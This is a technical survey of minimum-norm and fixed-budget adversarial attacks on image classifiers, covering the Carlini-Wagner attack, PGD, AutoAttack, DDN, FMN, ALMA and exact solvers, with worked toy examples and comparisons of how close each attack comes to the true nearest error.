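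Varying the temperature T distinguished the effect on attacks from the effect on the network. In the original work on MNIST, the success rate of JSMA fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner trained networks across the same range and found that the mean distance to the adversarial examples from their L2 attack was unrelated to temperature, with a correlation of −0.05. Dividing the logits by T did not restore the effectiveness of the fast gradient sign attack, and this result remained unexplained.

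Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without running the search on the distilled network. An adversarial example for one network often fools another, and they expected this to happen more often when the first network misclassified the example firmly, which a higher κ requires. They trained two ordinary MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and raised κ from 0 to 40. The share of examples that also fooled the second network rose steadily and levelled off near 100% at κ ≈ 20. When the second network was distilled, the share reached 100% at κ = 40.

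## Other ways of finding adversarial examples

The Carlini-Wagner attack is a minimum-norm attack, one that looks for the smallest change that causes an error. A fixed-budget attack looks for any error within a preset distance ε. Rony and colleagues set the two problems side by side. For an input x with correct class y, they are:

Minimum-norm: minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the classifier not choosing y at x + δ
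Fixed-budget: minimise the probability of y at x + δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Both problems also keep every pixel between 0 and 1. The fixed-budget problem is easier because, if a step makes δ too long, the optimiser can shorten it to the permitted length, which is called projection. The other problem requires the image to be misclassified, and no equally simple correction turns a correctly classified image into a misclassified one.

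### Fast gradient sign and projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. At the time, making an adversarial example took an expensive constrained optimisation, so training networks on such examples was impractical. The new method needed only one gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

Here J is the loss, usually the cross-entropy for the correct class. If J were linear, the way to increase it most without changing any pixel by more than ε would be to move each pixel by ε in whichever direction raises J. The sign function gives those directions.

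On the toy classifier, with margin 3a + 4b − 4 and input (0.6, 0.8), the method lowers both coordinates by ε. With ε = 0.1 it gives (0.5, 0.7), where the margin is 0.3 and the classifier is still correct. With ε = 0.3 it gives (0.3, 0.5), where the margin is −1.1. This point is misclassified, but its L∞ distance from the input is more than twice that of the nearest misclassified point, which is 1/7 ≈ 0.143 away.

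A network's gradient changes as the image changes, so a single gradient can be a poor guide for a large step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that, on some datasets, the network still classified some images correctly after the method was applied, however large they made ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + α · sign(∇J(xₖ)))

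Here α is the step size and P is the projection, which for L∞ clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) distinguishes PGD, which starts from a random point, from the earlier basic iterative method, which starts from the original input. Many researchers treat the two as the same.

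### Why a fixed-budget output is not a closest point

Starting from (0.6, 0.8) with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the iterative method moves to (0.5, 0.7), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.5), and the projection undoes every later step. The model already misclassifies (0.4, 0.6), but the method continues to (0.3, 0.5) because the loss is still rising and the objective does not penalise distance. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues call such methods maximum-confidence attacks in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021). These attacks resemble a Carlini-Wagner attack with a large κ, except that the user fixes the distance instead of the margin.

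The distances to such points mostly reflect the choice of ε. The toy inputs (0.51, 0.68) and (0.6, 0.8) lie 0.05 and 0.2 from the boundary in L2 distance, but an L2 attack with ε = 0.3 moves both by 0.3, which hides the fourfold difference. Some implementations stop at the first misclassified point, which is closer, but its distance depends on the step size and the path.

An attack may use much less than its permitted budget, so Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, record the size of each change the attack actually made. They use L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

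One run therefore either finds an error within ε or doesn't. If it does, the distance to failure is at most the length of the change found, which may be shorter than ε. If it doesn't, there may still be an error within ε that this attack missed.

### AutoAttack

A single fixed-budget attack can fail because of its settings or its loss function. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which reduces this risk by combining four attacks with the same settings for every model.

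Two of the four attacks in AutoAttack are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that chooses its own step sizes. One uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which is based on the margin divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so it isn't affected by the large logits that made earlier attacks on defensive distillation fail. The other two attacks are FAB, a minimum-norm attack, and Square Attack, which makes random changes and needs no gradients.

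Combining attacks helps because, on some classifiers, one attack fails badly while another works. Even when two attacks succeed equally often, they may succeed on different inputs, so counting an input as broken if any attack breaks it gives a lower estimate of robustness.

AutoAttack evaluates only one ε at a time and does not return a minimum distance for each input. The amount of computation it needs also varies with the model. Scionis and colleagues counted each forward or backward pass through a network as a query, and found that one L2 evaluation took between 372 and 7,006 queries per input across 13 defended models.

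### Recovering a distance by repeating the attack

A fixed-budget attack tests only whether it can find an error within a distance ε, but running it at several values of ε gives an estimate of the distance to the nearest error. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* notes that solving the minimum-norm problem is equivalent to solving the fixed-budget problem for every ε. An error within some distance is also within every larger distance, so a binary search can look for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds.

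For the toy classifier under L∞, a search between 0 and 0.4 runs as follows:

| Run | ε | Error found? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.1 | No |
| 3 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.125 | No |
| 5 | 0.1375 | No |
| 6 | 0.14375 | Yes |

The distance to failure, 0.1429, lies between the last two values. The lower value is a valid bound because this classifier is linear, so the gradient sign gives the best direction. On a neural network, only the upper value is certain to be a valid bound, since a failed run may have missed a misclassified point.

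Attacks sometimes miss errors that a narrower search finds. Shirian and colleagues ran an L1 version of APGD against an ImageNet classifier, with and without an extra limit of 4/255 on the change to any one pixel value. The limit only reduces the set of allowed changes, so it cannot create new errors, yet adding it raised the success rate from 63.5% to 67.25%. They attribute the increase to the optimiser. A binary search over ε can go wrong for the same reason, if a run at a large ε fails and the search moves to even larger values.

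The same approach works for a whole dataset. Scionis and colleagues estimated AutoAttack's robustness-perturbation curve for each model by running the attack at ten values of ε and joining the results with straight lines. With a minimum-norm attack, one run per input is enough to estimate the whole curve, because we can then count the share of inputs with distances above any ε.

### Box-constrained L-BFGS

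The first attack on deep networks that sought a minimum distance was the one with which Szegedy and colleagues turned photographs into "ostriches". As Carlini and Wagner restate it, the attack minimises

c · ‖δ‖₂² + loss(x + δ, target class)

L-BFGS is an optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients. Its box-constrained version keeps pixels between 0 and 1 directly, without a change of variables. In this attack's objective, c multiplies the distance, so a larger c keeps the image closer to the original, the opposite of its effect in the Carlini-Wagner objective.

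Szegedy and colleagues note that this method would be exact if the loss were convex, meaning that it had a single valley, but a network's loss generally is not. Even in the convex case, c has to be just right. On the toy classifier the cross-entropy for the wrong class is log(1 + e^margin), so after a move of length s in the steepest direction the objective is

c · s² + log(1 + e^(1 − 5s))

The objective's minimum lies at the boundary, s = 0.2, only when c = 6.25. With c = 1, the minimum lies at about 0.485, more than twice that distance, because cross-entropy keeps falling past the boundary. With c above 6.25, the search stops before reaching the boundary. Carlini and Wagner removed this sensitivity by putting a floor on f, but their attack still runs repeatedly with different values of c.

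### DeepFool and other boundary methods

DeepFool, which is older than the Carlini-Wagner attack, has no constant c. It treats the margin m as linear around the current image, jumps to where that linear version reaches zero, and repeats:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − m(xₖ) / ‖∇m(xₖ)‖₂² · ∇m(xₖ)

On the toy classifier, DeepFool's first step is the move from the first section, which ends at the nearest boundary point, (0.48, 0.64). The small overshoot then carries the input across the boundary. With several classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each class's boundary and steps towards the closest.

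DeepFool can overestimate the distance to the boundary when the margin is nonlinear. Suppose an image has one pixel with brightness a, and the margin is 0.64 − a², so the boundary is at a = 0.8. At a = 0.4 the margin is 0.48 and falls at a rate of 0.8, so DeepFool steps by 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and lands at a = 1. The classifier is wrong there, so DeepFool stops and reports a distance of 0.6, before adding its overshoot. The true distance is 0.4.

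Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the algorithm as greedy and say it is not guaranteed to find the smallest change. In their 2015 tests on one CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with more than 50 seconds for the L-BFGS attack.

Matyasko and Chau (2021) point out in *PDPGD* that DeepFool also ignores the limits on pixel values when it computes a step. Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) includes those limits in its projection onto the linearised boundary and pulls each step back towards the original image. Its ordinary version needs a gradient for every class, which makes it impractical for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The Brendel & Bethge attack instead starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary towards the original, solving a small optimisation problem at each step.

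### Changing the radius during the search

Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) is an L2 attack that Rony and colleagues designed to avoid searching over c. It separates the direction of the change from its length. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Add a step of fixed length α to δ, in the direction that raises the loss.
2. Multiply the radius ε by 1 − γ if the current image is misclassified, and by 1 + γ if it is not.
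3. Rescale δ to length ε, and clip the pixels.

Whether the radius grows or shrinks depends only on the prediction, so the attack needs no constant to balance the loss against the distance. On the toy classifier, the direction is right from the first step and only the radius changes. With γ = 0.05 and a starting radius of 1, the radius rises once to 1.05 and then shrinks by 5% per step. After 34 steps it is 0.193, just inside the boundary. The next step raises it to 0.2029, where the classifier is wrong again.

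From then on, the radius alternates between values above and below 0.2. One increase and one decrease multiply it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the next errors lie at 0.2024 and 0.2019, approaching 0.2. On a curved boundary, the gradient steps also turn δ until it points straight at the boundary, after which the search adjusts only its length.

In 2018, Rony and colleagues needed less than 10 minutes to attack 1,000 ImageNet images with DDN and more than 35 hours with the Carlini-Wagner attack.

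DDN works only for L2. It always stretches or shrinks δ to exactly the current radius, which hampers the search under other distances, especially those that favour changing few pixels. Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), the attack of Pintor and colleagues, pulls δ back only when it lies outside the radius, and it works for L0, L1, L2 and L∞. It lowers the margin instead of raising the cross-entropy, because logits suffer less from the flat regions of the softmax. It sets the radius by one of three rules:

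- Before the first error, ε is the current length of δ plus the margin divided by its steepness.
- If the attack has found an error but the current image is correctly classified, ε grows by a factor of 1 + γ.
- If the current image is misclassified, ε shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ, or to the shortest successful change so far if that is smaller.

The first rule is DeepFool's linear estimate, with the steepness measured in a way that suits the chosen distance. On the toy classifier it gives the exact distances, 1/5 under L2 and 1/7 under L∞. On the one-pixel example it gives 0.6. DeepFool stops there, but FMN then shrinks the radius towards 0.4. The factor γ decreases over the run, so the swings across the boundary become smaller. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes a version that starts with no limit on the radius, so that the first steps can explore more widely.

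APGDmin applies the same idea to APGD, the main component of AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues introduced it in 2026 for L1, L2 and L∞, because APGD was among the best attacks for L1 and L∞ but had to be rerun for each ε. APGDmin keeps APGD's gradient steps but gives each image its own radius, which starts at the linear estimate. The radius shrinks towards the length of the shortest successful change after an error and expands otherwise. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size and restarts from the shortest successful change so far.

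Adjusting the radius during the attack removes the search over c, but all three attacks can still end at a point that is closest only within its part of the boundary, rather than at the nearest misclassified point overall.

### Adjusting the weight during the search

Another way to avoid repeated runs is to keep a weight on the error condition but update it at every step. ALMA, the attack from *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, minimises

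D(x, x + δ) + P(y, ρ, μ)

where D is the distance and y is a version of the DLR, positive while the classifier is right and negative once it is wrong. The penalty function P has a slope of exactly μ at the boundary, where y = 0, and ρ controls how sharply it bends:

P = μy + μρy² + ρ²y³/6 if y ≥ 0
P = μy/(1 − ρy) if y < 0

After each step, ALMA moves μ towards the slope of P at the current y. Suppose μ = ρ = 1. If y = 1, the slope is 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5, so μ rises. If y = −0.5, the slope is 1/1.5² ≈ 0.44, so μ falls. The weight μ therefore grows while the image is correctly classified and shrinks when it is misclassified.

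For the toy classifier, with squared L2 distance and the margin in place of the DLR, μ should settle at 0.08, because the minimum then lies exactly at the boundary. This is also the threshold for c that the Carlini-Wagner attack has to find through separate runs.

Updating μ at every step made its value jump, so ALMA averages each new value with earlier ones. On one MNIST image, this averaging reduced the L2 size of the final change from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA also raises ρ by 20% if ten steps pass without a misclassification or much progress. The method needs only the gradient of D, so it works for L1, L2 and measures of visible difference, such as the colour-difference formula CIEDE2000.

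The tests published with ALMA in 2020 show how much computation the search over c took. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three networks.

| Attack | Forward passes per image | Median L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, nine runs of 10,000 steps | 78,081 | 0.40 |
| APGD with a binary search over ε | 5,345 | 0.38 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 0.42 |
| FMN, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 0.40 |
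| ALMA, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 0.38 |

The distances differ by about a tenth, while the number of passes differs by a factor of 78.

Matyasko and Chau reach a similar method by treating the search as a two-player game. One player chooses the change δ to the image to reduce λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂ · loss. The other sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂, raising λ₂ while the classifier is right and lowering it when it is wrong. Both players move at every step, so the attack doesn't need a separate run for each choice of weights.

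The first version, PDGD, uses the gradient of the distance. L0 has no useful gradient, and L1 and L∞ have sharp corners that slow the optimiser. The second version, PDPGD, therefore takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then applies a proximal step, which finds the best compromise between staying near the result of the gradient step and reducing ‖δ‖.

For common distances, this compromise has a simple formula. Suppose the gradient step leaves four pixel changes of 0.3, 0.05, −0.4 and 0.02, and the threshold is 0.1. Under L0, the proximal step sets changes smaller in magnitude than the threshold to zero and keeps the rest, giving 0.3, 0, −0.4 and 0. Under L1, it also shrinks the remaining changes by 0.1, giving 0.2, 0, −0.3 and 0. Unlike the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack, PDPGD removes small changes within a single run.

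### A smooth count of changed pixels

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, deal with L0 by replacing the count of changed values with a smooth approximation:

sum over all pixel values of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.3 contributes 0.989, a change of −0.4 contributes 0.994, and an unchanged pixel contributes 0. The example from the first section, with changes of 0.3, 0, −0.4 and 0, scores 1.983 instead of 2. Unlike the exact count, this sum has a slope an optimiser can use.

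The attack divides the sum by the number of pixel values, adds a loss based on the margin, and minimises the total. While the classifier is right, the loss pushes the input towards an error. Once the classifier is wrong, the loss is zero and the attack reduces only the sum. Alternating between these two phases replaces the search over c. The attack also rescales the gradient so that its largest entry is 1.

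Minimizing a smooth count tends to leave many tiny changes that still add to the true L0 distance. σ-zero therefore sets every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero after each step. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises when the image is misclassified and falls when it is not. A pixel that returns to its original value can change again later, whereas the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack fixes such pixels permanently.

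### Attacks that use only the predicted label

All the attacks described so far, except Square Attack, are white-box attacks, which need the network's gradients. Morimoto and colleagues divide attacks without access to gradients into score-based attacks, which use the probabilities that the classifier returns, and decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label.

Decision-based attacks use only the classifier's label, which does not show which small change would bring a correctly classified image closer to an error. They therefore start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, often one that looks nothing like the original, and move it towards the original. The Boundary Attack tries random moves and keeps only those that leave the image misclassified. Over many moves, the image travels along the decision boundary towards the original.

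HopSkipJump uses its queries to estimate a direction. The toy classifier shows one round, starting from the misclassified point (0.6, 0):

1. A binary search on the line to the original, (0.6, 0.8), finds the boundary at (0.6, 0.55), a distance of 0.25 away from the original.
2. The attack tries many small random moves around that point and records which ones give an error. Their average shows that the error region lies in the direction (−3, −4).
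3. A move of 0.1 in that direction leads to (0.54, 0.47), inside the error region.
4. A second binary search towards the original finds the boundary at (0.56, 0.58), at a distance of 0.224.

Further rounds bring the distance closer to 0.2. Most of the computation goes into the second step, because a good estimate for an image with thousands of pixels needs many random moves.

An attack that stops early can return a point far from the nearest misclassified one. Morimoto and colleagues recover an adversarial example's original label by attacking it again, and they describe black-box examples that lie away from the decision boundary as a difficult case.

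Decision-based attacks use only the model's predicted labels, so they are useful when gradients are misleading. Defensive distillation, for example, enlarges the logits, which distorts the gradients but does not change the labels. Matyasko and Chau cite earlier advice to test a defence with both white-box and gradient-free attacks. If a model resists gradient-based attacks better than gradient-free ones, its gradients are probably masked.

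### What each method returns

Only some of these methods try to make their upper bound on the distance to failure small.

| Method | Distance | Access needed | What the returned point means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | L0, L2, L∞ | Gradients | Closest error found over runs with different c |
| Box-constrained L-BFGS | L2 | Gradients | Closest error found for one target class over different c |
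| DeepFool | L2, L∞ and other Lp | Gradients | First error reached by linear steps, with no later refinement |
| FAB | L1, L2, L∞ | Gradients for all or selected classes | Closest error found while following the boundary |
| DDN | L2 | Gradients | Closest error found as the radius moved |
| FMN | L0, L1, L2, L∞ | Gradients | Closest error found as the radius moved |
| APGDmin | L1, L2, L∞ | Gradients | Closest error found as the radius moved |
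| ALMA | L1, L2, measures of visible difference | Gradients | Closest error found as the weight moved |
| PDPGD | L0, L1, L2, L∞ | Gradients | Closest error found as the weight moved |
| σ-zero | L0 | Gradients | Error with the fewest changed values found |
| Fast gradient sign | L∞, with an L2 version | One gradient | A point about ε away, which may not be an error |
| PGD | L0, L1, L2, L∞ | Gradients | If an error, usually one near the edge of the budget |
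| AutoAttack | L1, L2, L∞ | Gradients and scores | An error within ε, not a closest point |
| Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump | L2; HopSkipJump also L∞ | Predicted labels | Closest error found with the queries spent |

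## How close the attack comes to the true nearest error

Every misclassified point an attack finds gives an upper bound on the distance to failure. To judge how far that bound is above the true distance, researchers need the true distance itself or a lower bound close to it. Exact solvers can compute the true distance for small networks, but for larger ones researchers can only compare attacks with one another.

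### Why the exact problem is hard

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU classifier gives a different label to any input within a radius ε of a given input. A proposed input is easy to check by running the classifier on it and measuring its distance from the original. But a method that always found such an input quickly could also be used to solve every other problem in NP quickly, and nobody knows such a method. Proving that no such input exists is coNP-complete and has no known fast method either.

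The proof works because ReLUs can compute logical operations. For example, if a and b are each 0 or 1, max(a + b − 1, 0) is 1 only when both are 1. A ReLU network can therefore compute a logical formula. Finding an input that changes the network's answer then amounts to finding values that make the formula true, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

The theorem assumes that every input fits in a limited number of bits and that any two different inputs are at least some minimum distance apart. Ordinary image files and 32-bit numbers meet both conditions. The theorem covers targeted and untargeted attacks under every Lp distance with p above zero, which includes L2 and L∞ but not L0.

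The result is also a worst-case one, about networks constructed for the proof. The nearest error is much easier to find for some classifiers. A formula gives it for a linear classifier, and Marro and Lombardi cite a fast exact method for classifiers that threshold a quadratic polynomial.

When c is large enough, finding the global minimum of the Carlini-Wagner objective is at least as hard as finding the nearest misclassified point, because the minimum gives that point. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find this minimum.

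Defending a network is probably even harder than attacking it, because the defender must find parameters for which no nearby input causes an error, while the attacker needs only one nearby input that does. Marro and Lombardi proved that choosing parameters to make a network robust at even one input is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, and theorists believe this class is strictly harder than NP.

### Exact answers for small networks

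Exact solvers use the fact that each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear, and finding its nearest error under L∞ is a routine calculation. The difficulty is that a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of states.

Solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but the running time still rises steeply. Weng and colleagues report that Reluplex, an early solver of this kind, could take a few hours to check one input to a network with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Reluplex handles L∞ distance directly and L1 with an extension, but is not easy to adapt to other distances.

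A solver finds the closest error by repeatedly testing whether any error lies within a given radius. A negative answer proves that there is none, whereas a failed attack does not. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes shrinking the radius until the solver proves that no error remains, and calls the last error found the "ground truth adversarial example". Suppose an L∞ attack on the toy classifier returned a point at a distance of 0.15. The solver would repeatedly halve the interval between 0 and 0.15, proving that there are no errors within 0.075, 0.1125, 0.1313 or 0.1406, and then finding one within 0.1453. The true distance, 1/7 ≈ 0.1429, lies between the last two values.

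In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) applied this method to the Carlini-Wagner attack, starting from the adversarial examples it found and using Reluplex to search for closer ones. They tested an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, under both L1 and L∞. For each combination of network and distance, they ran 90 searches, targeting each of the nine wrong classes for ten MNIST images.

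Reluplex ran out of time on some searches, so Carlini, Katz and colleagues averaged the results separately for the searches that finished and for all 90. Both averages may be biased. The searches that finished may have been the easier ones, while the average for all 90 includes unfinished searches that may have missed a closer error, which would make the attack look better than it was.

### The UG100 dataset

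Marro and Lombardi made a much larger comparison and released the results as a dataset called UG100. They used about 2,250 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image dataset, they trained three small architectures in three ways each, for a total of 18 networks with between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters. They then used an exact solver, MIPVerify, to search for the true L∞ distance to the nearest misclassified point, allowing up to two hours for the main run on each problem.

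They compared these distances with those from six attacks and from random noise. The table shows how far the mean distance exceeded the exact one when the attacks ran with the settings that gave them the most time. PGD and the fast gradient method searched for the smallest ε that worked.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Brendel & Bethge | 18.5% | 508.7% |
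| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Fast gradient | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Closest result from all seven methods | 4.1% | 2.2% |

No attack did best on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Pooling the attacks and keeping the closest result for each image did far better than any single attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack found errors that the others missed. Without it, the pool's excess distance rose from 4.1% to 4.7% on MNIST and from 2.2% to 3.8% on CIFAR-10.

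On CIFAR-10, the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack overestimated the distance to the nearest misclassified point by 10.7%. It lowered its threshold in steps of only 1%, which could account for an excess of about 1%, so most of the error must have come from the search itself. More computing time did not always improve accuracy. The Brendel & Bethge attack overestimated the CIFAR-10 distances by 509% with the slower settings but by only 51% with faster ones.

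Marro and Lombardi left out cases in which MIPVerify could not determine the exact distance, about 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. If the attacks did worse on those cases, the published gaps would be too small. For one CIFAR-10 architecture, however, the solver determined the exact distance in every case, under all three kinds of training, and the pool's excess was between 2.1% and 3.1%, close to the overall average. The exclusions therefore probably do not explain the small gaps.

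An overestimate matters less if it is predictable. If an attack always returned a distance 10% too long, dividing by 1.1 would give the exact answer. The pool's distances were nearly this predictable, since a straight line fitted to them explained more than 99% of the variation in the true distances. For the Carlini-Wagner attack alone, the figure was 91% on MNIST and 93% on CIFAR-10.

Corrections were less reliable at the extremes. Marro and Lombardi fitted lines intended to lie above the true distance for 99% of images, but on one adversarially trained MNIST network, the line did so for only 90% of held-out images. Fitting a correction also requires exact distances, which are available only for small networks. The networks tested reached at most 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the gaps may not carry over to larger, more accurate networks.

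The comparison, including test runs, took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster. With faster settings, the attacks ran in about eight hours on one desktop computer, and their pooled distances were almost as close to the exact ones, exceeding them by 4.7% and 2.0%.

### A bound close to the boundary

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid exact solvers by bounding the error of a very simple search. From the input, they follow the direction in which the margin falls fastest, in a straight line, until they reach the boundary. Call the length of that line t and the true L2 distance d. Since the line ends at the boundary, d is at most t. They proved that, for any ρ between √2 and 2,

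t/ρ < d ≤ t

as long as the input lies within some radius σ of the boundary. With ρ = 1.461, the value they recommend, a line of length 0.3 means that the true distance is between 0.205 and 0.3.

The line can be longer than the shortest path because the gradient at the input may point in a slightly wrong direction or because the boundary may curve away. If the boundary were flat and the direction wrong by an angle α, the line would have length d/cos α, so an error of 30° would add 15%. Both the angle and the curvature stay small when the input is close enough to a smooth boundary. If the angle stays below α and the boundary lies within a slab that extends cos(2α) · d to either side, the line is at most 2cos(α) · d long. For α up to 45°, the factor ρ = 2cos(α) ranges from √2 to 2.

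The radius σ is larger when the margin is steep and its gradient changes slowly. For the linear toy classifier, the gradient is constant, so the bound holds at every distance and t equals d.

The theorem is harder to apply to a real network. It assumes that the margin is smooth, and ReLU networks have corners, but Brau and colleagues argue that a smooth function can stand in for the network. The theorem also guarantees that σ exists but doesn't give its value, so they had to estimate it from data. Their estimates on four networks were 0.59 for MNIST, 0.58 for traffic signs, 0.13 for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images.

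Those estimates used the closest result from three attacks in place of the true distances. If the true distances were shorter, the ratio t/d would be larger and σ might be smaller than estimated. A test found signs of this. It ran four attacks limited to changes no longer than t/1.461, which should all have failed. None succeeded on MNIST or traffic signs, but a few did on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

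One of the three reference attacks was a penalty search modelled on the Carlini-Wagner attack. Its mean distances were 2% to 5% above the best of the three, compared with 10% to 19% for DDN. However, it needed at least 30,000 network evaluations per image, while DDN needed 1,000.

CLEVER also estimates a lower bound, by sampling gradients around the input and extrapolating to the steepest one. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) points out that CLEVER's bound is a statistical estimate, so only the attack's upper bound is guaranteed. When Brau and colleagues limited CLEVER to 20 gradient evaluations per class, its estimated lower bound exceeded the shortest known distance to an error for 32% to 67% of images near the boundary. This was a severe test, since the recommended number of evaluations is 512,000.

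### The best result from a pool of attacks

For the large networks used in practice, researchers usually run many attacks on each image and keep the closest error they find, instead of computing the exact nearest one. The robustness-perturbation curve drawn from the distances to these errors is called the attack frontier, and it is the lowest curve that these attacks can produce.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, score each attack by how close its own curve comes to the frontier. Scionis and colleagues call this score the Attack Optimality Index (AOI):

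AOI = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area under the frontier)

Here ρ(0) is the classifier's ordinary accuracy, and ε₀ is the distance at which the frontier reaches zero. Both areas cover distances from 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 100%, and one that finds no errors closer than ε₀ on correctly classified images scores 0%.

Suppose two attacks find these distances for three correctly classified images:

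| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| Attack B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Frontier | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The frontier reaches zero at ε₀ = 0.4. The area under each curve is the mean of its distances, counting any above 0.4 as 0.4. The areas are 0.317 for A, 0.333 for B and 0.3 for the frontier. A's score is therefore (0.4 − 0.317)/(0.4 − 0.3) = 83%, and B's is 67%.

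These scores depend on the pool. If a third attack found errors at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the frontier would move to those distances and ε₀ would fall to 0.3. A's score would drop to 33% and B's to zero, although neither attack had changed. A high score means an attack did nearly as well as the rest of its pool, but every attack in the pool could still be far from the true distance.

### Where the Carlini-Wagner attack ranks

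Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 classifiers, and tested the better ones on four ImageNet classifiers as well. For L2 on CIFAR-10, DDN and APGD had the highest average score across the classifiers, 92.9%. The best Carlini-Wagner implementation's published scores average about 82%, which puts the attack ninth of the 15 L2 attacks.

The attack did worse under L∞. One implementation averaged 62.5%, among the five lowest results on CIFAR-10. Another found an error for every image on one adversarially trained classifier, a success rate of 100%, but scored only 0.6% because the errors were so far from the original images.

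Cinà and colleagues allowed 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, which put the Carlini-Wagner attack at a disadvantage. Its full search can use 180,000, so they shortened it to about 1% of that. In the tests published with ALMA, the full search nearly matched the best attacks, so the attack's low rank under the smaller budget is mostly because it converges slowly.

The choice of software also mattered. On the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, five libraries' versions of the L2 attack scored 96.0%, 95.8%, 95.5%, 84.8% and 65.3%. The version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which scored 84.8%, computes the gradients of two logits separately and so uses up its passes sooner. Siedel and colleagues also had trouble with ART, because its PGD attacks do not stop at the first error, which makes them unsuitable for measuring distance.

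### Attack ensembles

Since different attacks miss different errors, Scionis and colleagues set out in July 2026 to find which combinations come closest to the frontier for a given amount of computation. They used seven solvers (PDPGD, PDGD, FMN, APGDmin, ALMA, DDN and σ-zero) but not the Carlini-Wagner attack. They ran most solvers from several random starting points and also aimed each solver at the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.

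A greedy procedure built the ensembles on 17 defended models, using 1,000 images for each. It repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack raised the average AOI most per added query. The resulting ensembles used 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, each extending the one before.

DDN received no queries in the L2 ensembles, although it had led the L2 ranking in AttackBench. ALMA had ranked below the Carlini-Wagner attack, but its main run received the maximum of 1,000 queries in every L2 ensemble. The two studies used different models, but even on the same models, the best ensemble need not contain the attacks that rank highest individually. A strong attack adds little if the other members already find the same errors, and an attack that sometimes fails badly can add a lot if it does best on other images.

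Scionis and colleagues then compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on 13 held-out models. The table gives the results for 12,000 queries. The last column compares robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly, at the single ε that AutoAttack normally uses.

| Distance | Mean AOI of the ensemble | Models where its AOI matched or beat AutoAttack's | Models where it matched or lowered AutoAttack's robust accuracy |
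|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L∞ | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The largest improvement was under L2. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified at ε = 3, and the ensemble left 15.5%. Under L∞, AutoAttack was still better at its usual ε, by an average of 0.2 percentage points. It also used fewer than 12,000 queries at that ε on every model, but it has to run again for each further point on the curve. Under L2, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack's AOI on 12 models with only 4,000 queries.

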